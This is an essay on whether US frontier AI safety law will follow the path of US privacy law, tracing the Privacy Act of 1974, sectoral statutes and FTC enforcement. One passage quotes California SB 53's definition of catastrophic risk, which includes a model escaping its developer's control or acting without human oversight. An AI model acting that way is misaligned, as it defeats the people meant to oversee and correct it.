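# What US privacy law predicts for governing frontier AI risk

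## Privacy law, frontier AI and the terms of the comparison

The United States has no general federal law on personal data. Congress passed its first privacy statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in 1970 and has since added others for particular industries and kinds of record. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, polices some of what those statutes miss, and twenty states have general privacy laws. Almost every other country has a national law on personal data, as *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0* (Schwartz, 2026) points out.

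Something similar may now be happening with artificial intelligence. California and New York have passed safety laws for the most capable AI models, while Congress still had several rival bills pending in December 2026. The question is whether a country that has gone more than fifty years without a comprehensive privacy law will govern the safety of these models as it has governed privacy: state by state, through agencies with older and more general powers, and mostly after something has gone wrong.

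### Comprehensive and sectoral law

A comprehensive privacy law is a single statute that covers personal data across most of the economy. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to both hospitals and social networks.

A sectoral law covers one industry or one type of record. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is a very clear example. It applies to a "video tape service provider", a phrase that made sense when people rented cassettes, and judges now have to work out what it means. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that the act does not cover an ordinary trip to the cinema, even if the cinema's website shows trailers. Schwartz argues more generally that the reach of each sectoral statute depends on the technology Congress had in mind when it wrote the statute.

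Americans call the combination of sectoral statutes, FTC enforcement and differing state laws a patchwork. The word is usually a complaint.

### Preemption, floors, ceilings and lawsuits

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state rules, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguishes cases where Congress writes an explicit preemption clause from those where courts infer its intent. Courts infer that intent where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room (nuclear safety is a standard example), where a company could not obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The Supreme Court has even inferred preemption of claims that a statute's own preemption clause did not reach, so the wording of a clause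 never fully settles how much state law survives.

The terms floor and ceiling describe how much room Congress leaves the states to regulate. The medical privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is a floor, so hospitals everywhere must meet it and a state may demand more. The Fair Credit Reporting Act contains ceilings, which since 1996 have barred states from regulating certain subjects the act covers, such as prescreening, in which lenders search credit files to pick people for offers. On other subjects, the act overrides only state laws that are inconsistent with it, so a single statute can bar state regulation of some subjects and allow it on others. Congress can also set a ceiling to expire, as it did with those in the credit reporting act. The expiry date reopened the debate in 2003, and Congress then removed it.

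Congress apparently cannot bar states from regulating a field without also creating a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a Supreme Court holding to that effect. Historically, Congress has usually supplied a substantive rule anyway when preempting state law.

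A private right of action lets individuals, not just officials, sue over a violation. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives people that right over data such as face scans. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built its database from billions of images scraped from sites such as Facebook. A lawsuit accused the company of breaking the Illinois act and privacy laws in several other states, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

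### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so American legislators have mostly used the amount of computation spent on training instead. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law from a public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature seems to have known that computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, since the law requires a state department to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update these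 definitions.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. In California it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form elsewhere.

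Other American bills differ mainly in their thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts these at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The European Union also counts violations of rights and harm to the environment. This difference matters for a comparison with privacy because California's definition would not cover a model's leak of a million medical files if nobody died or lost property.

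A law can try to prevent harm (*ex ante*) or respond to it afterwards (*ex post*). Curl and Rozenshtein count licensing and compulsory testing before release as preventive, and incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority about specified failures, as mainly a response. The strongest preventive tool is the legal power to block a model's release before it has hurt anyone. A lawsuit does some of both, since it compensates the victim and deters other companies, though Clearview had already collected people's faces by the time it settled.

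Their test for choosing between prevention and waiting depends on the kind of harm. Prevention is more valuable when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast to remedy, and most of the harms that the catastrophic-risk laws target fit that description. But prevention requires lawmakers to guess the harm in advance, and they may guess too broadly because the technology has so many uses. Waiting lets them learn more first, though people may get hurt in the meantime.

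### Who has drawn the parallel

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024, to protect people from discrimination by automated systems that help decide on jobs, loans or housing. Two months later the Free State Foundation (2024), a free-market think tank, reported a sense of déjà vu and wondered whether a patchwork of state laws would follow, as it had for privacy. The privacy lawyer Li, in *Comparing EU and US AI legislation*, compared the moment to 2020, when companies had barely adjusted to the GDPR before state privacy laws began arriving. According to Axios' *Notes from inside the policy patchwork* (2024), states were drawing lessons from privacy and trying to make their AI laws more uniform, though Axios still expected perhaps twenty different approaches.

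In October 2025, Tech Brew published *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?* In it, Tyler Thompson, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said AI law could well follow that path, though many people do not want it to. He expected all fifty states to eventually have privacy laws, each at least slightly different. Jonathan Tam of Baker & McKenzie thought a patchwork of state laws was unavoidable in the short to medium term. The article also describes the enforcement system that AI law would inherit if it followed the same path. Most state privacy laws have no private right of action, so enforcement rests on state attorneys general. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said that large companies treat the small chance of a case as a cost of doing business.

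These are impressions from practitioners, but lawyers at the firm Constangy went further and proposed a mechanism. Constangy's *Back to the future* (2025) counts two new state privacy laws in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2024. The sequel, *Back to the Future, Part II*, attributes the jump to states copying a milder text from Virginia and Colorado, after finding California's law too close to Europe's. The firm expected AI laws to spread similarly. It also expected Congress to fail again over which agency should enforce the law and whether it should override state laws, the same two disputes that had hampered the privacy bills.

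The same lawyers saw differences between AI and privacy. States can extend existing consumer and discrimination law to AI, which they could seldom do for privacy. AI also covers so many kinds of systems that the bills differ in what they regulate. More than 200 state legislators worked together early on to harmonize their AI bills, until the Future of Privacy Forum, the policy group that convened them, withdrew under pressure.

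Andrews (2025), a staff writer at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reported in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation* that officials from the Texas and Massachusetts attorneys general's offices expected narrow AI laws on child safety, consumer rights and synthetic media, rather than the comprehensive model that 19 states had by then adopted for privacy. If they are right, the parallel between privacy and AI law is already weaker among the states than it looks. It holds better for Congress. In *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, a joint presentation by the Forum and the IAPP, Rice and Zweifel-Keegan describe dozens of federal AI bills and very few enactments, with the states leading on legislation.

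Both supporters and opponents of state AI laws cite the privacy parallel. Weinberg (2025), in *States should be allowed to regulate AI because realistically Congress won't*, calls privacy "a close parallel" and concludes that Congress should leave the states alone. Weinberg founded DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy. *The preemption fight goes far beyond AI*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, traces the industry's complaint about a "patchwork" to California's 2020 privacy ballot initiative. The Free State Foundation sees the same history as a reason to fear state laws.

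More awkwardly, those who draw the parallel make opposite forecasts about how privacy law will develop. Thompson and Tam expect a lasting patchwork. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, describes a familiar pattern in which the states move first and Congress eventually responds, often with provisions borrowed from state law. It concedes that the federal outcome for privacy remains uncertain.

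Most of these comparisons also concern AI law in general, with Colorado's act as the usual example. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press calls both Colorado's act and SB 53 landmark AI legislation although they deal with completely different problems. Even if regulation of biased hiring software follows the same path as privacy law, a law about engineered pathogens may not. K&L Gates is a partial exception, because its lawyers noted in May 2026 that the White House was considering government clearance before the release of certain frontier models, which falls outside the privacy pattern. The order issued in June was voluntary, according to CSIS.

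### When a precedent predicts

Schwartz acknowledges that an earlier forecast he made from precedent was wrong. In environmental law, state rules had led companies to seek a federal law that would override them, a pattern the scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman named "defensive preemption". In 2009 Schwartz expected the same in privacy, with Congress at least consolidating the states' sectoral rules. Instead, the states kept legislating and Congress did not consolidate their rules. All fifty states now require notification of data breaches, while the only federal requirement covers health data.

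Car emissions are an example of the environmental version. California issued the first limits in the early 1960s, over the industry's objections, and carmakers then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and others began considering their own. Congress authorized federal rules in 1965 and overrode the states in 1967, with an exception for California. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions for federal action from this and similar cases. The market has to be truly national, the industry has to fear multiplying state rules more than any single federal rule, and federal action has to come after state laws start to conflict but before they become entrenched.

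A past outcome is a guide to a future one only if its causes are present again. Resemblance is a weaker basis for prediction, since a stalled Congress, an active California and an industry worried about fragmentation also described the politics of car emissions for a while. The analysis therefore has to identify what caused the privacy outcome before looking for the same causes in frontier AI.

Schwartz calls it "an open question" why Congress has been so inactive on privacy, and offers two guesses. One is that Congress has so many chokepoints that only bills with overwhelming support from both parties get through. That would hold back an AI bill just as much. The other is that technology companies distrust federal solutions and would rather live with the state laws they know. Whether frontier developers feel the same needs separate evidence.

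The word "comprehensive" can also mislead here. A frontier safety law would bind a few companies and address one family of risks, so it would look more like the Fair Credit Reporting Act than the GDPR. Congress has never passed a broad privacy law, but it passed many narrow ones between 1970 and 1999, and then almost stopped. The prediction that frontier AI will go the way of privacy is therefore unclear without specifying which part of that record applies.

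If frontier AI follows the path privacy law has taken over the last two decades, there will be no federal statute with binding safety duties, state laws will vary in strength, and enforcement will come mainly after incidents. A federal law imposing such duties on developers would be evidence against this forecast, and a federal power to block releases would be stronger evidence. A minimal federal standard that preempted stronger state laws would match neither the forecast nor the laws that would contradict it, and the White House has asked Congress for something close to that.

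## How Congress came to regulate privacy sector by sector

On May 1, 1974, Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina and three colleagues introduced S. 3418, a bill to regulate every government body and private organization that kept a system of personal records. It would have put them all under one set of rules and created a Federal Privacy Board to enforce those rules. On December 31 President Gerald Ford signed a much narrower law, the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies to federal agencies and almost nobody else and has no board to enforce it. Congress had already regulated credit bureaus in 1970, and after 1974 it continued to legislate for one kind of record at a time.

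### The 1973 report

The demand for general rules grew out of a fight over a proposed government database. In the mid-1960s several reports recommended pooling federal agencies' records in a national data bank, and subcommittees of both chambers spent years attacking the idea. In *The Privacy Act of 1974*, Zang (2024) traces the argument through the hearings. Charles Reich of Yale Law School told the House in 1966 that secretly sending out bad information about people denies them due process, because they do not know what is in the file or what others conclude from it. Alan Westin of Columbia University told the Senate in 1968 that privacy is a person's right to decide who learns what about him, and when. He also reported that most computer specialists thought the data bank was probably dead. The Senate hearings of 1971 turned to safeguards for the records that agencies already held.

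In February 1972 Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare (HEW), appointed an advisory committee on computerized personal records. Its members included computer specialists, lawyers, state legislators and a union official. Most of them felt no urgency about the subject at first, as they admitted in HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which appeared in July 1973. Testimony from more than 100 witnesses changed their minds, and they proposed five principles:

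- No organization may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organization uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organization from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend their records.
- Organizations must make sure that their records are reliable for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

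Lawyers call these the fair information practices. They give people rights against record keepers, but none of them forbids an organization from collecting anything. They depend heavily on people using those rights.

The committee wanted Congress to turn the principles into a Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated personal data systems, public and private. Violating the code would be an "unfair information practice", with civil and criminal penalties. Individuals could sue, alone or as a class, for actual losses, fixed sums and punitive damages, and recover their legal costs if they won. Until Congress acted, the committee wanted federal agencies to follow the code themselves and impose it wherever their existing authority allowed.

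### How the bill lost the private sector

Ervin was unusually well placed to get such a law passed. He chaired the Senate Government Operations Committee, the Judiciary subcommittee on constitutional rights and the committee investigating Watergate. In June 1974 his constitutional rights subcommittee published a four-year survey that counted 858 data banks in 54 federal agencies. Ervin had also publicized an Army program in which agents took notes on dissenters at churches, campuses and public meetings, and analysts sorted the dissenters by political belief in computer files.

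Private records worried people too. In a February 1974 radio address on privacy, President Richard Nixon warned about the government's 7,000 computers and the information accumulating with bankers, employers, charities and credit agencies (IAPP, 2024).

At the hearings on S. 3418 that June, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued for keeping the bill's full coverage. Its witness pointed out that the five largest credit reporting companies had files on 54 million people, and that a single bureau in Connecticut supplied life insurers with medical information on 13 million. Business representatives wanted the private sector left out. They objected that Congress had not built a hearing record on it, that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already applied to part of it, and that companies would have to pass compliance costs on to consumers.

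Two people who had done much to advance privacy protection also argued for narrowing the bill. Westin thought it impractical and dangerous for the government to supervise possibly hundreds of thousands of separate files. He preferred a national commission to study the large private systems and push their owners towards voluntary codes. Richardson, who had commissioned the HEW report, agreed that the hearing record was thin. He suggested a body to investigate particular industries and tell Congress where it found a need for a law. Most business representatives supported a study or at least did not oppose one.

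The Senate Committee on Government Operations set out these arguments in *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) but compromised on both coverage and enforcement. It said it lacked the time and investigators to document private abuses and draft the complex rules they required. It also dropped the board, which could have issued cease-and-desist orders, because it did not think it had enough evidence to justify such powers and because statements from industry led it to expect considerable cooperation. It kept a five-member Privacy Protection Commission, which could issue subpoenas, inspect federal data banks, publish a directory of them and study data banks outside the federal government. The committee left open the possibility that Congress would add regulatory powers later.

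Beverage (1976), in a Duke Law Journal note also called *The Privacy Act of 1974*, gives a simpler reason for the act's focus on federal agencies. Congress thought the federal government had the most information and the greatest capacity for harm, so it dealt with it first and left other systems for later study. The two accounts are compatible, but the committee's is more useful for comparison with AI because it shows who asked for the delay and what they offered in exchange.

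In the same Senate report, Westin warned the committee that if Congress did not act in 1974 or 1975, organizations would build large computer systems without any standards, and changing them afterwards would be extremely expensive. The public might eventually have to choose between interrupting vital services and going without protection. His examples were mostly public programs, such as national health insurance, but the reasoning applies equally to banks and insurers. By advising Congress to study the private sector first, he accepted the same risk for private systems.

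### The last week of the session

The House had its own bill, H.R. 16373, from a subcommittee led by William Moorhead of Pennsylvania. It applied only to federal agencies and left each agency to administer the rules itself. The House Committee on Government Operations acknowledged in its report on the bill, *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974), that Congress had been dealing with privacy "on a piecemeal basis". Ford endorsed the House bill on October 9. The House passed it by 353 votes to 1 on November 21, and the Senate approved Ervin's bill the same day.

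Congress was about to adjourn, so the two chambers reconciled their texts without the usual conference committee. *The Privacy Act* (Relyea, 2002), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the rare arrangement they used instead. Ervin and Moorhead had their committees' staffs negotiate a common version. The staffs reduced 108 substantive differences to eight, and the committees' leaders settled those. In the main concession, they turned the Senate's commission into a temporary study body. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's own staff, took over its oversight work but got no authority to enforce the act. The Senate voted 77 to 8 for its version of the compromise on December 17, and the two chambers agreed on the final wording the next day.

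Members badly wanted a law before the session ended, both as a Watergate reform and as a tribute to Ervin, who was retiring. The deadline probably helped those who wanted the weaker version, since Congress would otherwise have to start again in January without Ervin. The lopsided votes do not measure support for a general privacy law, because the committee had removed the private sector from the bill before the Senate voted.

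According to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress passed the act "in great haste", and the original committee reports are of limited use in interpreting the final text. Federal courts disagreed for two decades about what a person had to prove to collect the act's minimum payment of $1,000. The Supreme Court settled the question in Doe v. Chao (2004). The Labor Department had sent a man's Social Security number to other claimants, employers and lawyers. Although the government admitted that this broke the law, the Court held that he could collect nothing without proving actual damages. Zang argues that the ruling removed most of the act's remaining force, since many people whose records an agency discloses suffer only distress.

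### The commission that recommended a law for each sector

Congress asked the Privacy Protection Study Commission, a temporary body, how far the Privacy Act's principles should apply beyond federal agencies. The commission delivered its report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*, to President Jimmy Carter in July 1977.

Congress's sector-by-sector approach to privacy began with two people whom the law had failed to protect. Catherine Tarver, a mother on welfare in Washington State, temporarily lost custody of her children after a caseworker accused her of neglect in a report. A court cleared her, but the agency kept the report in her file because it would hear complaints only about eligibility for benefits. Federal agents suspected Mitchell Miller, a Georgia businessman, of making untaxed whiskey, and his banks gave them his records without telling him. The Supreme Court held in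 1976 that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in them.

The commission also found that a record's protection could depend on who compiled it. The law restricted the use of a report on someone if an investigative agency compiled it, but not if an insurer or employer compiled the same report for the same purpose.

The commission proposed three objectives for every kind of record keeper: less intrusion, fairer decisions, and confidentiality that people could enforce in court. But it wanted the duties to vary by type of record keeper. Patients and insurance customers would have a general right to see their records. Bank customers and borrowers would have that right only after an adverse decision, because banks already kept them informed about their accounts. Employers would have to stop collecting arrest records for hiring and promotion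 unless a law required it. Individuals would enforce their own confidentiality rights, with the government acting mostly as a referee through the courts. The commission also wanted a permanent, independent federal privacy body.

There was a serious argument for treating sectors differently, since a bank and a hospital keep records for different reasons and identical rules could serve both badly. But the commission meant to cover all the main sectors at about the same time and judge them against the same objectives. Congress instead took them up years apart, whenever something drew its attention to one.

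The commission closed on September 30, 1977 (Krauss, 1978, *Privacy protection study*), less than three months after it reported. In 1978 Congress responded to the Miller ruling with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally gives bank customers notice and a chance to object when a federal agency wants their records. The Congressional Research Service (2004) was therefore a little too harsh in concluding that the commission's recommendations "were not legislatively implemented", but the commission had no successor to press for the rest of them.

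### Scandals and larger bills

Gellman (2025) spent 17 years on the staff of a House subcommittee responsible for privacy. *Is There Any Way Forward for Privacy Legislation in the United States?* goes through the federal statutes and draws attention to the committee that produced each one. These laws' origins explain a good deal about their limits.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 came from the banking committees, after years of complaints about unfair credit files. A privacy subcommittee of House Government Operations had done much to expose these problems in its 1968 hearings on credit bureaus. The act gave people rights over their credit files, though Gellman thinks it took several major amendments to make it truly effective. It was part of a larger banking law that also contained the Bank Secrecy Act, which made banks keep copies of customers' checks and which Miller later challenged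 without success.

Congress passed a separate law for student records in 1974, while Ervin's bill, S. 3418, was still before the Senate. Senator James Buckley of New York had urged the committee to cover student records in that bill. He also added them to an education bill through a Senate floor amendment, which became the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. The department responsible found the text impossible to implement and asked Congress for help. The education committees then rewrote nearly all of it.

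The 1984 privacy rules for cable television were partly due to the 1977 commission. One of its former staff members had become a key aide on the Commerce Committee, with enough influence to put privacy provisions into a broad cable bill. The industry accepted them as a minor concession to get a law it badly wanted.

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is the clearest case of a law that followed a scandal. In 1987, during the fight over Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, a Washington newspaper published a list of the films his family had rented. Members of Congress feared the same might happen to them. Gellman points out that because the Judiciary Committee wrote the bill, it could include a criminal provision and a right to sue, but no real regulatory regime.

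In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress responded with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which limited the release of such records and passed as part of the big crime bill of 1994.

HIPAA, passed in 1996, was an insurance and billing law in which privacy was an afterthought. Several committees, including those for health and finance, worked on it but could not agree on privacy rules. Instead, they set a three-year deadline for a separate medical privacy statute and required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write the rules if Congress missed it. Congress did miss it, in 1999, and HHS issued its rules at the end of 2000. Gellman calls them decent, and some states later adjusted their own laws to match. HIPAA is the most encouraging precedent in the list because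 its fallback to HHS produced national rules even though Congress could not agree on any.

The Commerce committees handled the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, after the FTC told Congress that children's websites were collecting personal data with little involvement from parents. The act requires a parent's consent before a site aimed at children collects data from anyone under 13. Congress passed it as part of a large spending law, about three months after the bill was introduced.

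The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the banking committees' overhaul of financial regulation, included a few pages of privacy provisions for banks. Under these provisions, customers get a notice and can refuse some sharing of their data with outside companies. Gellman thinks consumers would be better off if Congress repealed the provisions, because banks have used them to tell states that federal law already covers the subject.

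From these cases he concludes that "No congressional committee can address privacy comprehensively." Each committee can write rules for the industries it oversees, using the enforcement tools it controls, but a general law would have to cross all of those jurisdictions. He adds that even where a single committee has jurisdiction, Congress rarely reforms an old privacy law meaningfully.

The history of S. 3418 gives his argument some support. The Government Operations Committee knew the federal agencies well, and it pulled back where the bill reached industries that other committees oversaw. But the committee blamed a lack of time and evidence, and did not mention jurisdiction. The Commerce committees have also drafted broad privacy bills since 2000, so the division of labor among committees cannot be the whole explanation.

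A frontier AI safety law covering a handful of developers would cross fewer committee boundaries than a law on all personal data, but California's definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, which would interest several committees. Judging by the privacy record, a federal rule, if one came, might be a few pages in a bill about something else.

### One heart reading, three holders

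Suppose that a heart trace shows that a woman has an irregular rhythm. Which federal law protects it depends on who has it.

If a hospital recorded the trace, HIPAA's privacy rule applies. The hospital may use it for her treatment, for billing and for its own operations without asking her. It needs her written permission to sell the trace or use it for most marketing. She can get a copy and ask for corrections. HHS enforces the rule, and she cannot sue under it. HIPAA sets a minimum, so any stricter state law also applies.

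Now suppose that her watch recorded the same trace and stored it in a fitness app she chose herself. HIPAA would not apply, because it covers only health care providers that bill electronically, health plans, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors working for any of these. These are the parties to an insurance claim, which is what Congress was mainly regulating in 1996. Even if the hospital had recorded the trace and sent it to the app at her request, HIPAA would not protect the app's copy. If the hospital had supplied the app as part of her care, HIPAA would normally apply.

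When HIPAA doesn't cover a health app, its users rely mainly on the FTC. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its users or treats them unfairly, and its rule on health data breaches requires many of these apps to tell users when someone obtains their data without permission. If a user is 12, the app usually needs a parent's consent to collect her data. Some states have added stronger protections.

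The app may then sell the trace to a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. No general federal statute covers data brokers, so much depends on the buyer's purpose. If the broker puts the trace into a report that an insurer, lender or employer will use to judge her, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her see and dispute the report, and the broker generally needs her consent to include medical information. If the broker sells the trace for advertising, that act generally does not apply, and she must again rely on the FTC and her state's laws. A federal statute that Congress passed in 2024 as part of a foreign aid package also bars brokers from selling sensitive data, including health data, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies under their control.

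Her medical information is the same in all three cases, but it has the weakest protection with the broker, a company she may never have heard of. No committee planned this. Congress wrote HIPAA with insurance claims in mind and the credit reporting act with loan applications in mind, and it wasn't thinking about fitness apps in either case.

### Do Americans simply see privacy differently?

A common explanation for this is cultural. The legal historian James Whitman argued in 2004 that Europeans understand privacy as dignity, which includes control over how others see them, while Americans understand it as liberty, above all against the state. If that is right, Congress bound federal agencies and spared companies because it followed American values. The Privacy Act fits this account fairly well. Ervin presented his bill as a reaffirmation of limited government, and the Senate report gives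 far more space to Army spies and census questionnaires than to credit bureaus.

In reply, Zang argues that the idea of giving people control over data about themselves took shape in American hearings and scholarship, then succeeded abroad while US courts weakened it. He cites a UNESCO report that credited Westin's 1967 book with drawing attention outside the United States to computers and privacy. International guidelines from 1980 and a European convention from 1981 reflect the same principles as the Privacy Act. Germany's constitutional court made control over one's own data a constitutional right in 1983, and courts in South Korea, Taiwan and India later did much the same.

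Zang's own dates do not support the strongest version of this claim. His table of European laws shows that the German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in October 1970 and Sweden passed one in May 1973. Both came before the HEW report and the Privacy Act, so the act cannot have inspired them. The HEW committee had also read Swedish, Canadian and British reports, so the influence ran in both directions. The evidence is better for the influence of Westin's book and the hearings of the 1960s, which came first.

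Still, Zang's history also weakens the cultural explanation. Sweden's Data Inspection Board could issue permits, supervise and enforce. Ervin's bill of May 1974 also included a board with real powers, and it covered private companies. Senators from both parties sponsored it, and the witnesses who opposed its full scope cited cost, practicality and a lack of evidence. Those witnesses included Westin, the American whose ideas Zang credits with so much influence abroad. A national preference for leaving companies alone may help explain why Congress found it easy to postpone regulating the private sector, but it does not explain why the bill covered companies.

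The First Amendment is a more lasting difference between the US and other countries. The 1977 commission deliberately avoided regulating the content of private records, partly because the Supreme Court had recently extended free speech protection to commercial information. This protection could limit a privacy law even if Congress were eager to pass one. But it does not explain why the Senate committee dropped the private sector in 1974, because the committee did not give free speech as a reason.

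A cultural explanation also leaves out the effect of the narrow laws themselves. In 1974 companies cited the four-year-old Fair Credit Reporting Act as a reason not to apply S. 3418 to the private sector. Banks later used Gramm-Leach-Bliley in much the same way to oppose state privacy laws. A narrow law addresses the abuse that caused the most alarm and lets the industry argue that no more regulation is needed. A narrow federal statute on frontier AI would let developers make the same argument.

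## The Federal Trade Commission as a substitute regulator

The woman whose fitness app sold her heart trace has to rely mainly on the FTC to protect her privacy, as do most customers of online shops, search engines and social networks. Congress never chose the agency as a general privacy regulator. It created the FTC in 1914 to keep competition fair, and in 1938 it added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency used the ban against false advertising and dangerous products, among other things. In the late 1990s it began to regulate privacy by enforcing companies' voluntary privacy promises.

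Frontier developers also publish promises about how they will test their models and when they will withhold them. The FTC can enforce these promises under existing law, and in 2026 it opened an investigation that may lead it to try.

### How a broken promise becomes a case

In 1995 Congress urged the FTC to look into consumer privacy. The agency at first preferred self-regulation because it feared that rules would stifle online business. Companies would write their own privacy policies, and the FTC would take action against companies that broke them. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that this threat of enforcement gave American self-regulation nearly all of its legitimacy.

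The FTC's legal theory is deception. A company deceives consumers if it makes a claim, omits information or does something that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, or that any particular customer was misled.

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, a website where members built their own home pages. GeoCities asked for personal details at registration and told members it would not share certain optional information without their permission. The FTC alleged that it shared the information anyway, with companies that used it for advertising. In August 1998 GeoCities agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing or paying any money. The settlement order barred it from misrepresenting its practices and required it to post a clear privacy notice and get parents'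 consent before collecting data from young children.

Most later cases followed the same course. FTC staff investigate, usually in private, and draft a complaint and a proposed order. The company signs the order without admitting liability and gives up its right to court review. The public has 30 days to comment, and the commissioners then make the order final. From then on, the company owes a civil penalty for each violation of the order. The maximum was $16,000 per violation in 2014, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $50,000.

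The FTC's orders grew more demanding. In 2011, after a dispute over its social network Buzz, Google agreed to run a "comprehensive privacy program", which meant identifying risks, training employees, putting someone in charge and paying an outside professional to assess the results. Other companies had to delete data, send refunds or repair software on customers' computers. Solove and Hartzog found that 86 of the 154 orders they studied had terms lasting twenty years.

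By 2000 the FTC had decided that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a privacy statute, but Congress did not pass one. The agency's reach still expanded, as Congress had already given it authority over children's privacy in 1998 and part of financial privacy in 1999. In 2000 the Commerce Department agreed with European regulators that American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they promised to follow seven principles. The FTC became responsible for enforcing those promises because the United States had no data protection authority.

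### Unfairness, for when there is no promise

It is hard to bring a deception case against a company that has made no promises, but Section 5 also bans unfair practices. Under the test Congress set, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The hotel company Wyndham challenged the FTC's use of this test for data security. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that the hackers took more than 619,000 payment card numbers and caused $10.6 million in fraud. Hotel guests could not have checked Wyndham's firewalls or passwords before booking, and they benefited little from the company's savings on security.

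Wyndham argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies what the law required. In August 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. The court explained that the test involves weighing the probability and expected size of the harm against the cost of better security. Wyndham settled that December, agreeing to twenty years of security obligations with annual audits but paying no fine.

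LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, did better in court. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with data on about 9,300 patients. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013, although it could not show that an identity thief had ever used the file. An FTC administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015, finding that harm was possible but not probable. The commissioners overruled him in 2016, reasoning that a practice can be unfair even when injury is unlikely, if the possible injury is large enough.

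That principle would suit catastrophic risk very well, but the Eleventh Circuit was skeptical of it. When the court suspended the FTC's order in November 2016, it doubted that "likely" could reasonably include something with a low likelihood. In its final decision of June 2018, it assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct was unfair, but threw out the order because it did not forbid any specific act. The order required LabMD to make its security program reasonable, which the court thought was too vague for any judge to enforce. LabMD had stopped doing tests in 2014, partly, its owner claimed, because of the cost of the case.

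The IAPP has published a similar complaint that the unfairness test requires proof of injury, which is often hard to show in privacy cases because someone whose data a company misuses may never lose any money.

### Do settlements make law?

Almost no FTC privacy cases reach a judge. Solove and Hartzog reviewed 154 FTC privacy complaints and found that all but six had settled. By 2014 one had led to a judicial opinion, in which the Tenth Circuit held that Section 5 covers unfair practices that more specific laws do not yet address.

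They argue that the settlements nonetheless work like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. Privacy lawyers study each new order closely. One leading practitioner told them he read every order immediately, because any company with the same practices could expect an investigation. The FTC also tended to stay consistent with its earlier cases, and its standards grew more specific over time. At first it mostly enforced what companies had promised. Later it objected to misleading design, inadequate notice and poor security, which created some basic protections that did not depend on a promise.

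This is a convincing description of how corporate lawyers behaved, but as a claim about law it has weak points, some of which appear in the article itself. The law treats a consent order much like a contract, so it binds only the company that signed it. The Third Circuit remarked in the Wyndham case that consent orders were of little use for working out what Section 5 requires, since the companies admit no liability and the terms only concern their future conduct. The law professor Michael Scott thought the FTC's data security cases seemed to come at random and gave other companies little guidance.

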